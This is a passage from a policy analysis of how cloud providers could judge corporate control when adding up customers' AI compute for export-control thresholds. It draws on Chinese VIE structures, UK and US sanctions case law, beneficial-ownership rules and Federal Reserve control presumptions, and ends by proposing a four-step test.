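A group just above the threshold might be tempted to stage a quarrel like this. Doing so would hurt a listed company, which would have to tell investors that it had lost a business and probably remove V from its accounts. A private group would lose little. The provider can check some of the facts itself, such as who pays T's bills and who holds the administrator accounts for its chips.

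Those facts may conflict for a while, with A holding the company seal and L's engineers holding the passwords. The provider could then count T's chips toward both A and L until one of them clearly has control. L would stay at 15,840,000 TPP and A would have 7,920,000 TPP. This adds little burden for L, which has already been through the closer checks.

A founder can also gain power from weak contracts without breaking them. Fried and Kamar argue that Ma could have had the VIEs threaten to stop honouring their contracts, and that Alibaba would not have sued because a court might have declared the whole arrangement illegal. In the example, such a threat would give A influence over L as well as V. That would be a reason to keep L and V in one group, but it would be unclear who heads the group.

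### The listed parent, the founder or the state

With A back at 52 percent of L's votes, several parties have some claim to T's chips.

| Party | Source of power | H100s it can direct |
|---|---|---|
| L, the listed parent | Shares in S; W's contracts with V | 1,000 |
| A, as founder | 52 percent of the votes in L | The same 1,000 |
| A and B, as nominees | Registered shares in V | None while they honour the contracts |
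| A state investor with 1 percent of V | A board seat and some vetoes | Probably none |

A directs L, so the two are not competing for control here. A provider's choice of which to put at the head of the group matters only if A also controls a company outside L.

Fried and Kamar's account of Alibaba is a real example of this problem. Ma owned less than 5 percent of Alibaba in early 2021. The Alibaba Partnership had appointed a majority of the company's directors, and a small committee effectively controlled the partnership. Fried and Kamar argue that Ma dominated the committee, and through it the partners, because he controlled Ant Group, which runs Alipay, and could affect their pay and jobs. In July 2020 Alibaba named the ten people behind its major VIEs. All were executives of Alibaba or Ant, so Ma had influence over them too.

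On this theory, Alibaba and Ant were one customer, although Alibaba owned only 33 percent of Ant. The theory depends on what Ma could have done to the executives, which a provider could hardly have worked out from a share register or a set of VIE contracts. The conclusion would also have gone out of date, because in January 2023 Ant announced changes that would leave Ma with about 6 percent of its votes.

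The Chinese state has taken small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares, in several internet companies. The social media company Weibo disclosed one in its annual report. In 2020 WangTouTongDa, a state-backed investor, paid 10.7 million yuan for 1 percent of Beijing Weimeng, one of Weibo's VIEs. The investor gained the right to appoint one of Weimeng's three directors and to veto certain content decisions and future financings. Weibo continued to consolidate Weimeng.

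These rights could greatly affect what appears on Weibo, but they don't amount to control of its compute. One director in three can't make Weimeng rent chips or decide what to train on them, and a veto over content can only block it. In 2021 a related state investor took 1 percent of the main Chinese company of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. If such investors counted as controllers, a provider might have to treat Weibo and ByteDance as one customer, even though they compete for users and advertising.

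The Chinese government has far more influence than a 1 percent shareholder normally would, but much of it comes from licensing and regulation, which also apply to companies with no state shareholder. Grouping companies on that basis would treat most of China's technology industry as a single customer. Government influence is more relevant to deciding which country a customer belongs to, and V is already Chinese by any of the usual tests. A state investor would deserve more attention if it could choose V's managers or approve V's spending on compute, or if it held its stake in a company that otherwise looked Singaporean.

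### Counting each chip once

T's 500 chips can properly count toward V, L and A at the same time, because a customer threshold applies to how much compute each can direct. Adding their totals together would count the same chips more than once.

Suppose T is the only Chinese-headquartered customer of a data center covered by the remote access rule, and uses 7,920,000 TPP, below the threshold of 12,000,000. If the operator listed V and L as two Chinese companies with access and counted T's chips once for each, it would get 15,840,000 TPP and wrongly conclude that it needed a licence.

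A rule can avoid this by basing every total on rental contracts. The provider records each contract once and lists everyone who controls the customer. It then adds up the contracts that list a controller to get that controller's total, and counts each contract once in the data center's total, however many controllers it lists.

Suppose A also owns a private company that rents 300 H100s.

| Total | Contracts included | H100s | TPP |
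|---|---|---|---|
| L | S and T | 1,000 | 15,840,000 |
| A | S, T and the private company | 1,300 | 20,592,000 |
| All contracts | S, T and the private company | 1,300 | 20,592,000 |

A's total of 1,300 chips already includes L's, so adding the two totals would wrongly give 2,300. For the same reason, the provider can run one set of closer checks on the whole group. This works only if the rule lets an individual head a group, as the CFIUS test does.

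Compute under joint control is harder to attribute, because neither party's total includes the other's. Two unrelated AI developers each own half of K and must run it by agreement. Suppose K rents 600 H100s and each developer rents another 400. If K's chips count in full toward both developers, each has 1,000 chips, or 15,840,000 TPP, and faces closer checks. If the rule splits K's chips equally, each has 700 chips, or 11,088,000 TPP, and neither faces closer checks.

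The better choice depends on how the developers share K's capacity. If each has a fixed half, neither can use more than 300 of K's chips, so dividing them is accurate. If they take turns using all 600 for weeks at a time, either can run a job on 1,000 chips, so the full count is more accurate. In both cases the developers and K together have 1,400 chips, which is what a data center serving all three should report.

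## What sanctions practice shows about judging control

Banks, traders and lawyers already have to judge control for themselves. Before a British bank sends money to a foreign company, it must consider whether a sanctioned person controls that company. The bank can't issue subpoenas as CFIUS can, and its customer may want the payment to go through that day. American sanctions law mostly requires a bank to check what percentage of the company sanctioned people own. British and American experience is probably the best evidence on how well private firms could apply a control test to compute.

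### The UK and EU tests

When the UK sanctions someone, British firms must freeze that person's assets and the assets of any company the person owns or controls. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the British Treasury, enforces the freeze. Its consultation paper, *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026), quotes the test from the Russia regulations. The test has two conditions, and a company counts as owned or controlled if either is met.

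The first condition covers a company if the sanctioned person holds more than 50 percent of its shares or votes, or can appoint or remove a majority of its directors. The second covers a company if it is reasonable to expect that the person could, if they chose, have its affairs run as they wish. They need this power only "in most cases or in significant respects", and can exercise it by any means.

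The first condition covers more than its percentages suggest. The law firm BCL Solicitors, in *‘Hypothetical Control’ In UK Sanctions* (2026), points out that the regulations treat a right as belonging to whoever controls it, and that an arrangement for controlling a right counts "whether or not it is legally enforceable". In the running example, L's subsidiary W controls all the votes in the Chinese VIE V through the nominees' proxies, so the UK test would treat those votes as W's. Doubts about whether a Chinese court would enforce the proxies would matter little as long as the nominees honoured them.

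The UK test therefore covers the whole group whether the sanctioned party is the listed parent L or its founder A, who holds most of L's votes. Because A owns most of V's shares but few of L's, OFAC's ownership rule covers V but not L if A is sanctioned, and L but not V if L is sanctioned.

| Sanctioned party | Also covered by the US ownership rule | Also covered by the UK test |
|---|---|---|
| L, the listed parent | W and S | W, S, V and T |
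| A, the founder | V and T | L, W, S, V and T |

The UK test is narrower than OFAC's in two ways. Its first condition requires ownership of more than 50 percent, so it misses a sanctioned person who owns exactly half of a joint venture. The test also doesn't add together the stakes of several sanctioned owners. OFSI reports that the government is considering changing both rules, which would match American and EU practice.

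The EU also looks beyond ownership. Unlike the UK's second condition, the EU Council's best-practice guidance lists signs of control that a bank can look for, such as the power to appoint most of a company's board, a contractual right to dominant influence over it, a right to use its assets, and running several companies as one business with consolidated accounts. A firm that finds one of these signs should presume control unless the evidence in the particular case suggests otherwise. L's relationship with V would show several of them.

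### Mints, Litasco and Hellard

English judges have read the second condition in at least three ways. In October 2023 the Court of Appeal decided *Mints -v- PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023), in which two Russian banks were suing members of the Mints family. The family argued that sanctions prevented the court from giving judgment for one of the banks, because President Putin controlled it and the UK had sanctioned him. Russia's central bank owned at least 97.9 percent of that bank, and the Russian parliament appoints the central bank's governor on the president's recommendation.

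The trial judge had held that political power over a company was not control. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the regulation sets no limit on the means of control. It said that Putin "could be deemed to control everything in Russia", and that if this was what the wording meant, ministers and Parliament should change it. The family still lost, because the court held that sanctions did not prevent it from giving judgment for a sanctioned party. Its remarks on control were therefore not binding, as WilmerHale's *Court Judgment Regarding Scope of the Ownership and Control Test* (2023) notes.

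However, British firms could not safely ignore the remarks. Simmons & Simmons' *Court suggests all Russian companies may be subject to sanctions* warned that a company paying its taxes in Russia was now likely to commit an offence unless it had a licence. The government then said in guidance, quoted in Comsure's *Sanctions Mints 2 Russian banks Mr Putin and the question of control*, that it did not regard Putin as controlling every Russian entity merely because he was president. Under the guidance, firms should find control of a private company only where they had enough evidence about that company.

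Less than six weeks after *Mints*, a High Court judge took a narrower view in *Litasco SA v Der Mond Oil and Gas Africa SA & Anor* (2023). A Swiss oil trader owned by the Russian company Lukoil was suing a Senegalese customer over an unpaid debt. The customer argued that sanctions barred it from paying because either Putin or Lukoil's founder controlled the trader. The founder had left his posts and held about 8.5 percent of Lukoil, and the judge called the argument about him "pure speculation".

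The judge was willing to assume that Putin could take over the trader if he wanted to. But he held that the test concerns influence a person already has, not a position the person could bring about. Otherwise, Putin would arguably control companies he had never heard of. The judge traced the test's wording to the definition of control in British broadcasting law, which Parliament widened in 2003 because the old definition was too easy to get around. Broadcasting regulators had looked specifically at control over the broadcasting business, and the judge similarly looked mainly at who could decide how the trader would use the money.

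This reading would suit compute. W already has power over V through its proxies, even if it never uses them, whereas the Chinese government would first have to nationalise V. *Litasco* also suggests asking who can decide how a company uses its chips, a narrower question than who has influence over it. In *Third Time Lucky?* (2023), Debevoise thought the decision made it unlikely that a merely hypothetical right to control would be enough, but was unsure whether the government would accept that. OFSI still says in its 2026 paper that a person can have control without exercising it.

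The third case shows how hard the test can be for a firm that tries to comply. In *Kevin Hellard & Ors v OJSC Rossiysky Kredit Bank* (2024), the trustees handling a Russian banker's bankruptcy in London had received claims of £741 million. Four failed Russian banks held 52.88 percent of the claims and four of the five seats on the creditors' committee. Letting the banks take part could expose the trustees to prosecution and large fines if Putin or the governor of Russia's central bank controlled them. But the banks could sue the trustees for shutting them out if nobody under sanctions had control.

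The trustees asked OFSI, which declined to give an opinion and did not attend the hearing, citing limited resources. They therefore needed a High Court judgment on how to treat four creditors. According to Conventus Law, the judge told them to treat the banks as not sanctioned unless new evidence emerged, and his reading of the test differed from those in both *Mints* and *Litasco*. He also sorted control into four kinds, which the running example can illustrate.

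| Kind of control | Example |
|---|---|
| A legal right to control now | W's voting proxies over V |
| Control in practice now, without a legal right | A registered owner who follows orders from Beijing but has signed nothing |
| A legal means of obtaining control later | W's option to buy V's shares |
| Good reason to think someone could take control in practice | A dismissed founder whose former colleagues might still obey him |

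OFSI's paper appears to swap two labels, calling the third kind "de facto" and the fourth "de jure". The slip is minor, but firms have to apply these categories under threat of a fine. Morgan Lewis' *‘Control’ for UK Sanctions Addressed in Hellard Case* (2024) describes the English cases up to then as few and "at times partly contradictory".

### What the control test costs firms

In February 2026, OFSI asked firms how they applied the test, especially to "hypothetical control", a power that someone has but is not using. The agency already suspected the test was making firms too cautious. Its *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026) describes firms that leave contracts or turn down new business because they can't tell whether a sanctioned person has control.

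The penalties encourage this. A firm commits a crime only if it knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was dealing with a sanctioned person's assets. But OFSI can impose a civil fine of up to £1 million or half the value of the funds, whichever is greater, without proving either. The judge in *Hellard* called this "somewhat unfair (if not Kafkaesque)". After a firm has made a mistake, OFSI may reduce the fine if the firm had examined the company's formal rights, looked for informal influence, questioned the company and repeated its checks.

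OFSI received 42 responses. According to its summary, *Ownership and control*, firms encountered hypothetical control most often in Russian cases and in cases involving state-linked companies, politically connected people and trusts. Costs rose when information was limited, because firms paid for extra research and legal advice, and senior staff had to review the decision. Some respondents gave figures for these costs, but the summary does not include them, nor does it show how often firms judge control incorrectly. Firms that dislike the test also had more reason to respond.

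In one of the most critical responses, BCL Solicitors argued that a company under a sanctioned person's secret influence won't volunteer the evidence, and that an independent company can't prove that no secret arrangement exists. Some companies therefore declare that they don't meet the test, which gives the bank almost no information. BCL also found it hard to isolate the cost of investigating hypothetical control, and thought the greatest harm might be to the credibility of the whole checking process.

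One of BCL's criticisms concerns OFSI's example of hypothetical control under the second condition. In it, a sanctioned founder gives all his shares in a company to three associates and resigns, but a deed still lets him replace most of the directors whenever he likes. BCL argues that a right to appoint most of the board already meets the first condition, and the text of the regulation supports this. A bank that obtained the deed would not need to speculate about what the founder could do.

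That weakens OFSI's case for the vaguer condition but doesn't defeat it. A founder who relied on a private promise from his three friends might leave no deed to find. The first condition covers unenforceable understandings too, but a bank would still need some evidence that one existed. The second condition lets a bank infer control from the surrounding facts, though some of those inferences will be wrong.

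Many suspected sanctions breaches have simpler causes than misjudged control. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, reviewed more than 150 of them. The most common causes were failures in screening names and poor handling of the resulting alerts, according to Mondaq's *UK Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). Firms may still judge control poorly, since a bank that overlooks a secret proxy may never learn of its mistake. Missed names are easier to detect because they leave a record that an auditor can find.

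### The American ownership line

OFAC's rule does not cover control, and at least one set of sanctions regulations now makes this law in a section headed *Entities of which one or more blocked persons is a member*. A bank can therefore generally deal with a company that a blocked person controls, but under FAQ 400 it cannot enter into contracts that the person signs for the company.

Checking a signature is much easier than judging a chief executive's influence. But a chief executive can easily have someone else sign contracts and may still decide their terms. FAQ 400 therefore stops some open dealings with blocked people but does little about hidden control.

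Even the ownership line is harder to apply than it looks. In 2023 Microsoft, one of the world's largest cloud providers, settled with OFAC after it and some subsidiaries had supplied software or services to blocked parties. According to *Old Rule, New Risk* (Torres, 2026), Microsoft's screening had missed companies that were not on the sanctions list but were at least half owned by people or companies that were. The mistake involved share ownership rather than secret contracts.

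### IPI Partners and GVA Capital

In 2025 OFAC punished two investment firms whose lawyers had relied on the 50 percent ownership threshold. Both firms had taken money connected with Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian businessman whom OFAC sanctioned in April 2018.

IPI Partners is a Chicago firm that buys, builds and runs data centers. Definition, a British Virgin Islands company, committed $50 million to one of IPI's funds in 2017 and 2018 (OFAC, 2025). A Delaware trust for Kerimov's family owned Definition. After OFAC sanctioned Kerimov, IPI asked a sanctions lawyer whether it had to freeze the investment. The trust's papers showed that the money had first come from Kerimov but gave him no role, and the lawyer concluded that he did not formally own half of Definition.

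IPI also checked the names in the documents against the sanctions list and obtained written assurances that Kerimov had no connection with Definition. The investigation was fairly careful on paper, but IPI had not told the lawyer that one of its senior people had spent an afternoon discussing investments with Kerimov at his estate in Nice. It also had not mentioned that this person knew Kerimov's nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, as Kerimov's representative, and had heard another contact described as Kerimov's "gatekeeper".

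IPI kept dealing with the nephew for four years. OFAC counted 51 apparent violations: 18 requests for capital, 20 payments of profits and 13 management fees. IPI settled for $11,485,352, 20 percent below the base penalty for a case that OFAC did not consider egregious.

GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, knew more because its managers had visited Kerimov in France in 2016 to get his personal approval for a $20 million investment in an American company, according to OFAC (2025). In May 2018 a lawyer wrongly advised GVA that the entity holding the investment was not blocked because Kerimov did not nominally own half of it, but also warned that no sale or transfer could involve him, even indirectly.

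GVA tried to sell the stake in 2019. The family trust's American fiduciary had to approve any sale, but GVA sent the terms to the nephew first, to find out what he and Kerimov thought. OFAC treated the case as egregious and imposed the legal maximum of $215,988,868. About $2 million of this was for failing to hand over documents, and the other $214 million was almost eleven times Kerimov's original investment.

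The December 2025 settlement over control of a trust, described earlier, followed the same pattern. Jenner & Block report that the trust's fiduciary, a lawyer, settled for $1,092,000 despite having received legal advice that the trust did not appear to be blocked.

In all three cases, OFAC relied heavily on what the firm or fiduciary knew from personal dealings. IPI and GVA had met Kerimov and knew that his nephew spoke for him. The cases show that a regulator can reasonably expect firms to act on such knowledge and pass it to their lawyers, but the cases are much weaker evidence that a firm could find a hidden controller it had never met.

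Penalties on this scale can also make a firm drop customers who are probably innocent. Suppose a provider earns $8.76 million a year from renting 500 H100s to T, of which $1.75 million is profit, and would be fined half a year's revenue, or $4.38 million, if T turned out to have a forbidden controller. The provider would expect to lose money on T only if the chance of a fine were above 40 percent. If the fine were ten times the annual revenue, that threshold would fall to 2 percent.

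### OFAC's guidance on sham transactions

On March 31, 2026, OFAC turned the lessons of these cases into general advice in its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion*, which concerns blocked people who formally give up property but keep an interest in it. In one example, the Russian businessman Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cyprus company to four Liechtenstein foundations, each benefiting one of his young children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest and stopped the foundations' money from moving through American banks.

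The guidance lists seven warning signs. Four concern the transfer itself: an unreasonable price, a relative or close associate as the buyer, no clear business purpose, and a date close to the imposition of sanctions. The other three are a needlessly complex structure, evasive answers, and the blocked person's continued involvement. No single sign is decisive, and a firm should consider all the circumstances. The guidance is not legally binding, but a firm would have trouble justifying a decision to ignore it.

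If the US blocked L, and L sold its Singapore subsidiary S to an employee for one dollar the following week, a bank would see several of these signs. V is different because L never owned V's shares and so had none to transfer. OFAC recommends using the warning signs where a blocked person had an earlier, documented interest in the property, which excludes most ordinary VIEs. Some VIEs might still look suspicious to a bank unfamiliar with them, because their registered owners are often trusted colleagues who bought their shares with borrowed money.

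Firms could once use the 50 percent line to judge roughly when to stop looking. Jenner & Block now call it "a floor, not a ceiling", a reading that brings American practice somewhat closer to the British test and its uncertainty. The gap is still wide, and Ropes & Gray's *OFAC and OFSI Publish Joint Comparative Guidance* identifies ownership and control as the area where the two countries' sanctions differ most. An American firm usually begins with a particular blocked person and piece of property, while a British one may have to consider what a sanctioned person could do to a company if they chose.

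### Which judgments private firms make well

Private firms seem able to apply a control test when it names specific rights and the documents are available. A bank with L's annual report could see that W votes V's shares and conclude that W controls V without a theory of influence. Such checks will still produce mistakes, as Microsoft's did, but an auditor can find them and the firm can correct them.

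Firms can also judge control from their own dealings, if the staff who meet the customer talk to the staff who vet the customer. Suppose N, the Singapore company with an employee as its registered owner, asked a bank for a loan. If N's director had to call Beijing before agreeing to the interest rate, the bank would have good evidence of who made N's decisions, even if it never saw N's contracts. If the director negotiated alone and gave consistent answers, the bank would probably accept N as independent, and it would be harsh to punish the bank for that.

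Firms judge control badly when the test depends on power that nobody has written down or used. Jack Ma's suspected influence over Alibaba's executives was one example, and Alibaba could not have proved that he lacked it. State influence is even harder to judge, because almost any large company in Russia or China is exposed to it. A firm has little to guide it except the size of the possible fine, so it may refuse legitimate customers and still accept a well-prepared evader.

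Someone with better information has to decide such cases. BCL Solicitors propose an impartial, judicial process that would give firms binding answers. The trustees in *Hellard* could get such answers only by going to court.

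## A control test for counting compute, tried on hard cases

A cloud provider would need a control test that its staff could apply using documents, usually within days. Several existing laws and proposals contain parts of such a test. They differ in who must supply the facts and how much judgment they leave to whoever applies them.

The least burdensome design is customer certification, the signed declaration suggested earlier for large compute customers. Whether an honest group with VIE contracts would identify itself depends on how the question is worded. If the form asks who "controls" V, the Chinese VIE in the running example, V's director could answer "A and B", because they are the registered shareholders. If it asks who can vote V's shares, the honest answer is W, the listed parent's subsidiary.

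A rule could also group companies by their consolidated accounts, despite the gaps already described for private groups and for joint ventures like Meta's.

### Beneficial ownership and the 2024 cloud proposal

Beneficial-ownership rules are meant to identify the people who own or control a company. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, defines a beneficial owner as anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company or has "substantial control" over it. Senior officers have substantial control, as does anyone who can appoint them, choose most of the directors or direct important decisions. A person can hold this power indirectly, including through nominees.

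FinCEN's register would be little help to a cloud provider. In March 2025 the agency exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting, which left only foreign companies that register to do business there. A Malaysian company like V's subsidiary T might never do so, and cloud providers can't search the register anyway.

The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud providers collect similar information themselves. Its Bureau of Industry and Security compared the proposal to know-your-customer rules in other industries. US providers would have to run customer identification programmes, verify foreign customers' identities and report some transactions involving large AI models, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. They would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers ran such programmes. The proposal's definition of a beneficial owner, quoted in the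 National Law Review, has the same two parts as FinCEN's.

The proposal has not become law. Comments closed in April 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, still lists it as proposed.

This definition would work fairly well on the running example. T would have to name A and B as owners, and A again as the person who directs V through the listed parent L and W's contracts. L's Singapore subsidiary S would name A too, because A has 52 percent of L's votes. A provider comparing the two lists would find A on both.

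FinCEN's definition identifies people, but a provider needs to group companies. Grouping every pair of customers that share a beneficial owner would link some companies that don't belong together. For example, a finance chief who works part-time for three start-ups is a senior officer of each, so under the definition that person has substantial control of all three. But they probably can't decide what any of the start-ups trains.

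### Affiliates in California's AI law

Some AI laws already group companies by control. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which regulates developers of the most powerful models, defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries, but it doesn't define control. W's contracts with V would probably count as control, but L could point out that it owns no shares in V, and a court would have to decide.

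The law uses this definition to add up revenue. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It becomes a "large" frontier developer, with extra duties such as publishing a safety framework, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. If S had trained such a model and had $300 million in revenue, and the rest of the group had another $300 million, S would be a large frontier developer only because of its affiliates.

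The law has no similar instruction to add up affiliates' compute. Suppose S trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and T then fine-tunes it with another 5 × 10²⁵. The model's total includes both stages, so the model is a frontier model at 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use, and neither S nor T has used 10²⁶ operations. One could argue that the group has made a frontier model but includes no frontier developer. A court might well reject that argument as contrary to the law's purpose, but the legislature could have ruled it out by adding "together with its affiliates", as it did for revenue.

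### The Federal Reserve's presumptions

American banking law has a much more detailed control test. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises any company that controls a bank, so investors often want to stay just short of control. By statute, a company has control if it can vote 25 percent of any class of a bank's voting shares, if it controls the election of most of the directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it has a "controlling influence". Congress added the third condition in 1970 because investors could stay below the numerical limits and still direct a bank.

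For decades the Federal Reserve decided such cases one at a time. In 2020 it published a set of rebuttable presumptions, which are facts that lead it to assume control unless the company shows otherwise. The table shows some of them, and the full list is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021).

| Investor's share of the votes | Other facts that create a presumption of control |
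|---|---|
| Any, or none | A contract lets the investor direct the company's general management or core decisions; or the investor consolidates the company under US accounting rules; or it holds a third of the total equity |
| 5 percent | It has a quarter of the board seats; or its employee is the chief executive; or it accounts for 10 percent of the company's revenue or expenses; or a contract lets it significantly restrict major decisions |
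| 10 percent | It does business with the company on terms that are not market terms; or it accounts for 5 percent of revenue or expenses |
| 15 percent | Its representative chairs the board; or it accounts for 2 percent of revenue or expenses |

An investor is presumed not to have control if it has less than 10 percent of the votes and fits none of the presumptions of control. This gives small investors some certainty, which CFIUS's approach to control doesn't offer.

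The link between L and V would be easy to establish under these rules. W can vote all of V's shares, far more than 25 percent, so the Federal Reserve wouldn't need a presumption of control. It could also rely on L's accounts.

Investors and banks complained that the thresholds were too low and would discourage investment in young technology companies. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) kept the thresholds but narrowed the test for business ties. The original test counted business that was large for either party. The final test counts it only if it is large for the company the investor might control, because an investor that depends on a company has a motive to influence it but may not be able to.

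Even the narrower version would work badly for compute. Large cloud companies often own minority stakes in AI developers that buy their services. Suppose a cloud company has 8 percent of the votes in a developer and its bills make up 40 percent of the developer's expenses. The presumption would apply, because it requires only 5 percent of the votes and 10 percent of the expenses. If the same were true of a second developer, the cloud company's compute total would include the compute of two rival developers, though it might have no say in what either trained.

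The low thresholds suit the purpose of the Federal Reserve, which quotes a court decision that control requires only "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank". A compute threshold depends on who can direct the chips, which takes more power than the potential to manipulate. But the Federal Reserve's treatment of lenders would work well for compute. It doesn't regard ordinary restrictions in a loan agreement as control unless the lender also has at least 5 percent of the votes. By the same reasoning, a customer that only prepaid a data center and took security over its equipment would not usually control the data center.

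The Federal Reserve's procedure would also be useful. If the Board makes a preliminary finding of control, the company has 30 days to submit a plan for ending the relationship, apply for approval, or contest the finding. A company that contests it can file a description of its relationships with the other company and copies of their agreements (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023).

### A test in four steps

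No regulator has adopted the test that follows. It is an original combination of parts of the rules above, with figures chosen for illustration.

The test begins with a declaration from every customer that rents at least 1,200,000 TPP (76 H100s), a tenth of the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in the earlier examples. The customer states who holds at least half of its shares or votes, whose accounts include it, who has any of the contractual powers listed below, and who will use the chips. The customer has 30 days to report a change. The provider then works through four steps.

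1. Ownership. The provider links two companies if one holds at least half of the other's shares or votes, or if the same person or company holds at least half of the shares or votes in each. It asks for certificates of incorporation, share registers, a group chart and the terms of any shares with special votes.
2. Consolidation. It links two companies if the same consolidated accounts include both. It asks for the latest audited accounts and a full list of subsidiaries and VIEs. A private group can supply a letter from its auditor instead.
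3. Contractual powers. It links two companies if one can cast at least half of the other's votes or choose most of its directors, set its spending on compute, decide what it trains or runs, or buy half of its shares (or name the buyer) for well below their value. It asks for proxies, options, management and service contracts, and a director's signed statement that the list is complete.
4. Referral. If the documents contradict each other or the provider's own records, the provider refers the case to the regulator. In the meantime it counts the chips toward both of the possible groups.

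The provider has to keep searching after it finds one link. In the ownership step, it traces T's shares to V. It then has to ask who consolidates V and who has contractual powers over it, because it would miss L if it stopped at V.

Chips under joint control count toward each controller, but the controllers remain separate customers.

As suggested earlier, a signed contract is presumed to give control unless the parties show that they no longer follow it. Board seats, loans, pledges and large business ties don't create a link by themselves, but they are a good reason to ask more questions.

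The number of documents depends on the compute tier. The totals in the next table include any companies the customer names in its declaration.

| Total rented | H100s | What the provider asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,200,000 TPP | Up to 75 | Ordinary identity and payment details |
| 1,200,000 TPP to just under 12,000,000 | 76 to 757 | The declaration, certificates of incorporation, share registers and published accounts |
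| 12,000,000 TPP or more | 758 or more | The same, plus unpublished accounts, copies of contracts and the director's statement |

The lower limit determines how many companies a group would have to split into to avoid the test. If checks start at a tenth of the threshold, ten companies below the limit can together rent at most 750 H100s, which is still under the threshold, so a group would need at least 11 to exceed it. If checks started at half the threshold, three companies would be enough.

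### Cost, vagueness and privacy

The staff costs look manageable. If a middle-tier check takes four hours per customer and a top-tier contract review takes 40, they cost $600 and $6,000 at $150 an hour. At the earlier price of $2 an hour for an H100, the smallest customer in the middle tier pays about $1.3 million a year and the smallest in the top tier about $13.3 million, so either check costs less than 0.1 percent of the customer's annual bill. For a customer that rents for only a week, the check costs more than 2 percent of the bill, which is a reason to let customers use one declaration for several rentals.

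These hours are guesses, and British experience with sanctions suggests that the bigger problem is firms turning away customers they can't assess. Listing the powers and documents should help with that. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the government's 2024 proposal didn't set sufficient standards for a "risk-based" identification programme. A rule that simply tells providers to look for control is open to a similar objection, but less so if it also says that a provider has done its job once it has asked for the listed documents, read them sensibly and referred any contradictions.

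Parts of the test are still vague. "Well below their value" needs a figure, and "decide what it trains" could cover anything from a parent's orders to a large client's contract for a custom model. A regulator could rule out the client's case by excluding power over a single project, and could publish answers to other questions as cases came up.

The documents would also be sensitive. CDT (2024), a digital-rights organisation, warned that collecting identity data from all users could make cloud providers attractive targets for attackers. It also argued that the proposed reports to the Commerce Department would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which requires the government to first obtain a subpoena, court order or warrant.

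Limiting the checks to customers with at least 76 H100s would address much of the first concern, because few private individuals rent that many. But proxies and shareholder agreements can reveal more about a company than a passport does about a person. The provider could read these documents in the customer's data room and keep only a record of what it had checked. The legal problem would affect the referral step, but the customer could send its own file to the regulator so that the provider didn't have to disclose anything, or Congress could authorise the referral.

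### Results for five cases

The table applies four tests to five cases. "CFIUS" means the definition of control in American foreign-investment rules.

| Case | Ownership test | Accounting test | CFIUS | Stepwise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Chinese VIE: S and T | Two customers | One customer | One customer | One customer, found in the consolidation step |
| Founder's separate offshore company: S and F | Two customers | Two customers | One customer | One customer, found in the ownership step |
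| Data-center financing vehicle, with developer M as its tenant | Chips go to the majority investor | Chips go to whoever consolidates the vehicle | Chips go to the majority investor, and perhaps also to M | Chips go to M, as the user |
| Azure in China: Microsoft and 21Vianet | Separate | Separate | Depends on the terms of the licence | Separate, unless the licence includes a listed power |
| Independent compute reseller: R and its customer S | Separate, with all the chips counted as R's | Same | Same, unless S has broad vetoes | Separate, but S's rented chips count toward S |

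### The standard VIE

S and T each rent 500 H100s, as before. In this harder case, A has transferred V's shares to two employees who own nothing else. No person then has half of the shares or votes in both L and V, so the ownership step does not link them.

L's accounts include V, however, and the provider can trace T to those accounts through V's name. The total is 15,840,000 TPP. If L were private and published nothing, T would have to disclose W's proxies in its declaration, and the provider would make the link in the contractual step. CFIUS would reach the same result through the proxies. Only the ownership test gives a different result, because it considers shares alone.

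L could try to avoid the contractual step by rewriting the agreements. W might give up its proxies and rely on private promises from the nominees to vote as W wishes. Those promises would still count, but the provider would be much less likely to find out about them.

A listed group has a good reason not to do this, since without the proxies it might have to drop V's revenue from its accounts. The test is weaker for private groups because they have less to lose.

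The Federal Reserve has a rule for investors that nominally give up control. A company that controlled another at any time in the previous two years and still has at least 15 percent of its votes is usually still presumed to control it. That rule would not cover L, which has never held a share in V. A compute rule could instead keep counting two companies' compute together for a year after they report that a contractual link has ended, unless the regulator agrees that they have really separated.

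Chinese companies might object that these requirements fall mainly on them. A group that holds everything through shares needs only a share register and a chart, while a group with a VIE has to produce accounts and perhaps contracts. The objection has some merit, since Chinese law created the need for VIEs and the companies can't change that law.

But an ownership test treats the same companies more leniently than others, since L's group could rent twice as many chips before facing closer checks. The stepwise test removes that advantage, and it applies in the same way to an American company with a nominee shareholder. Officials could still treat customers unequally in the referral step if they investigated Chinese customers on weaker evidence. A regulator could guard against this by publishing the number of cases it received from each country and how it decided them.

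### The founder's separate company

Suppose L has no VIE, and its only compute is the 500 H100s that S rents. A, who has 8 percent of L's shares and 52 percent of its votes, also owns all of F, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. F rents 400 H100s. The two together have:

7,920,000 + 6,336,000 = 14,256,000 TPP

The ownership test counts only A's 8 percent of L, and the accounting test doesn't cover individuals. The CFIUS and stepwise tests find the link because both count A's votes and allow an individual to head a group.

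The case for grouping is weaker here than for the VIE. Outside investors own 92 percent of L and could object if A used S's chips to help F. A might therefore try to rebut the presumption by showing that L's independent directors must approve any dealings with F and that the two companies have separate engineers and provider accounts. If all this were true, the provider could refer the case to the regulator, which might reasonably treat the companies as separate.

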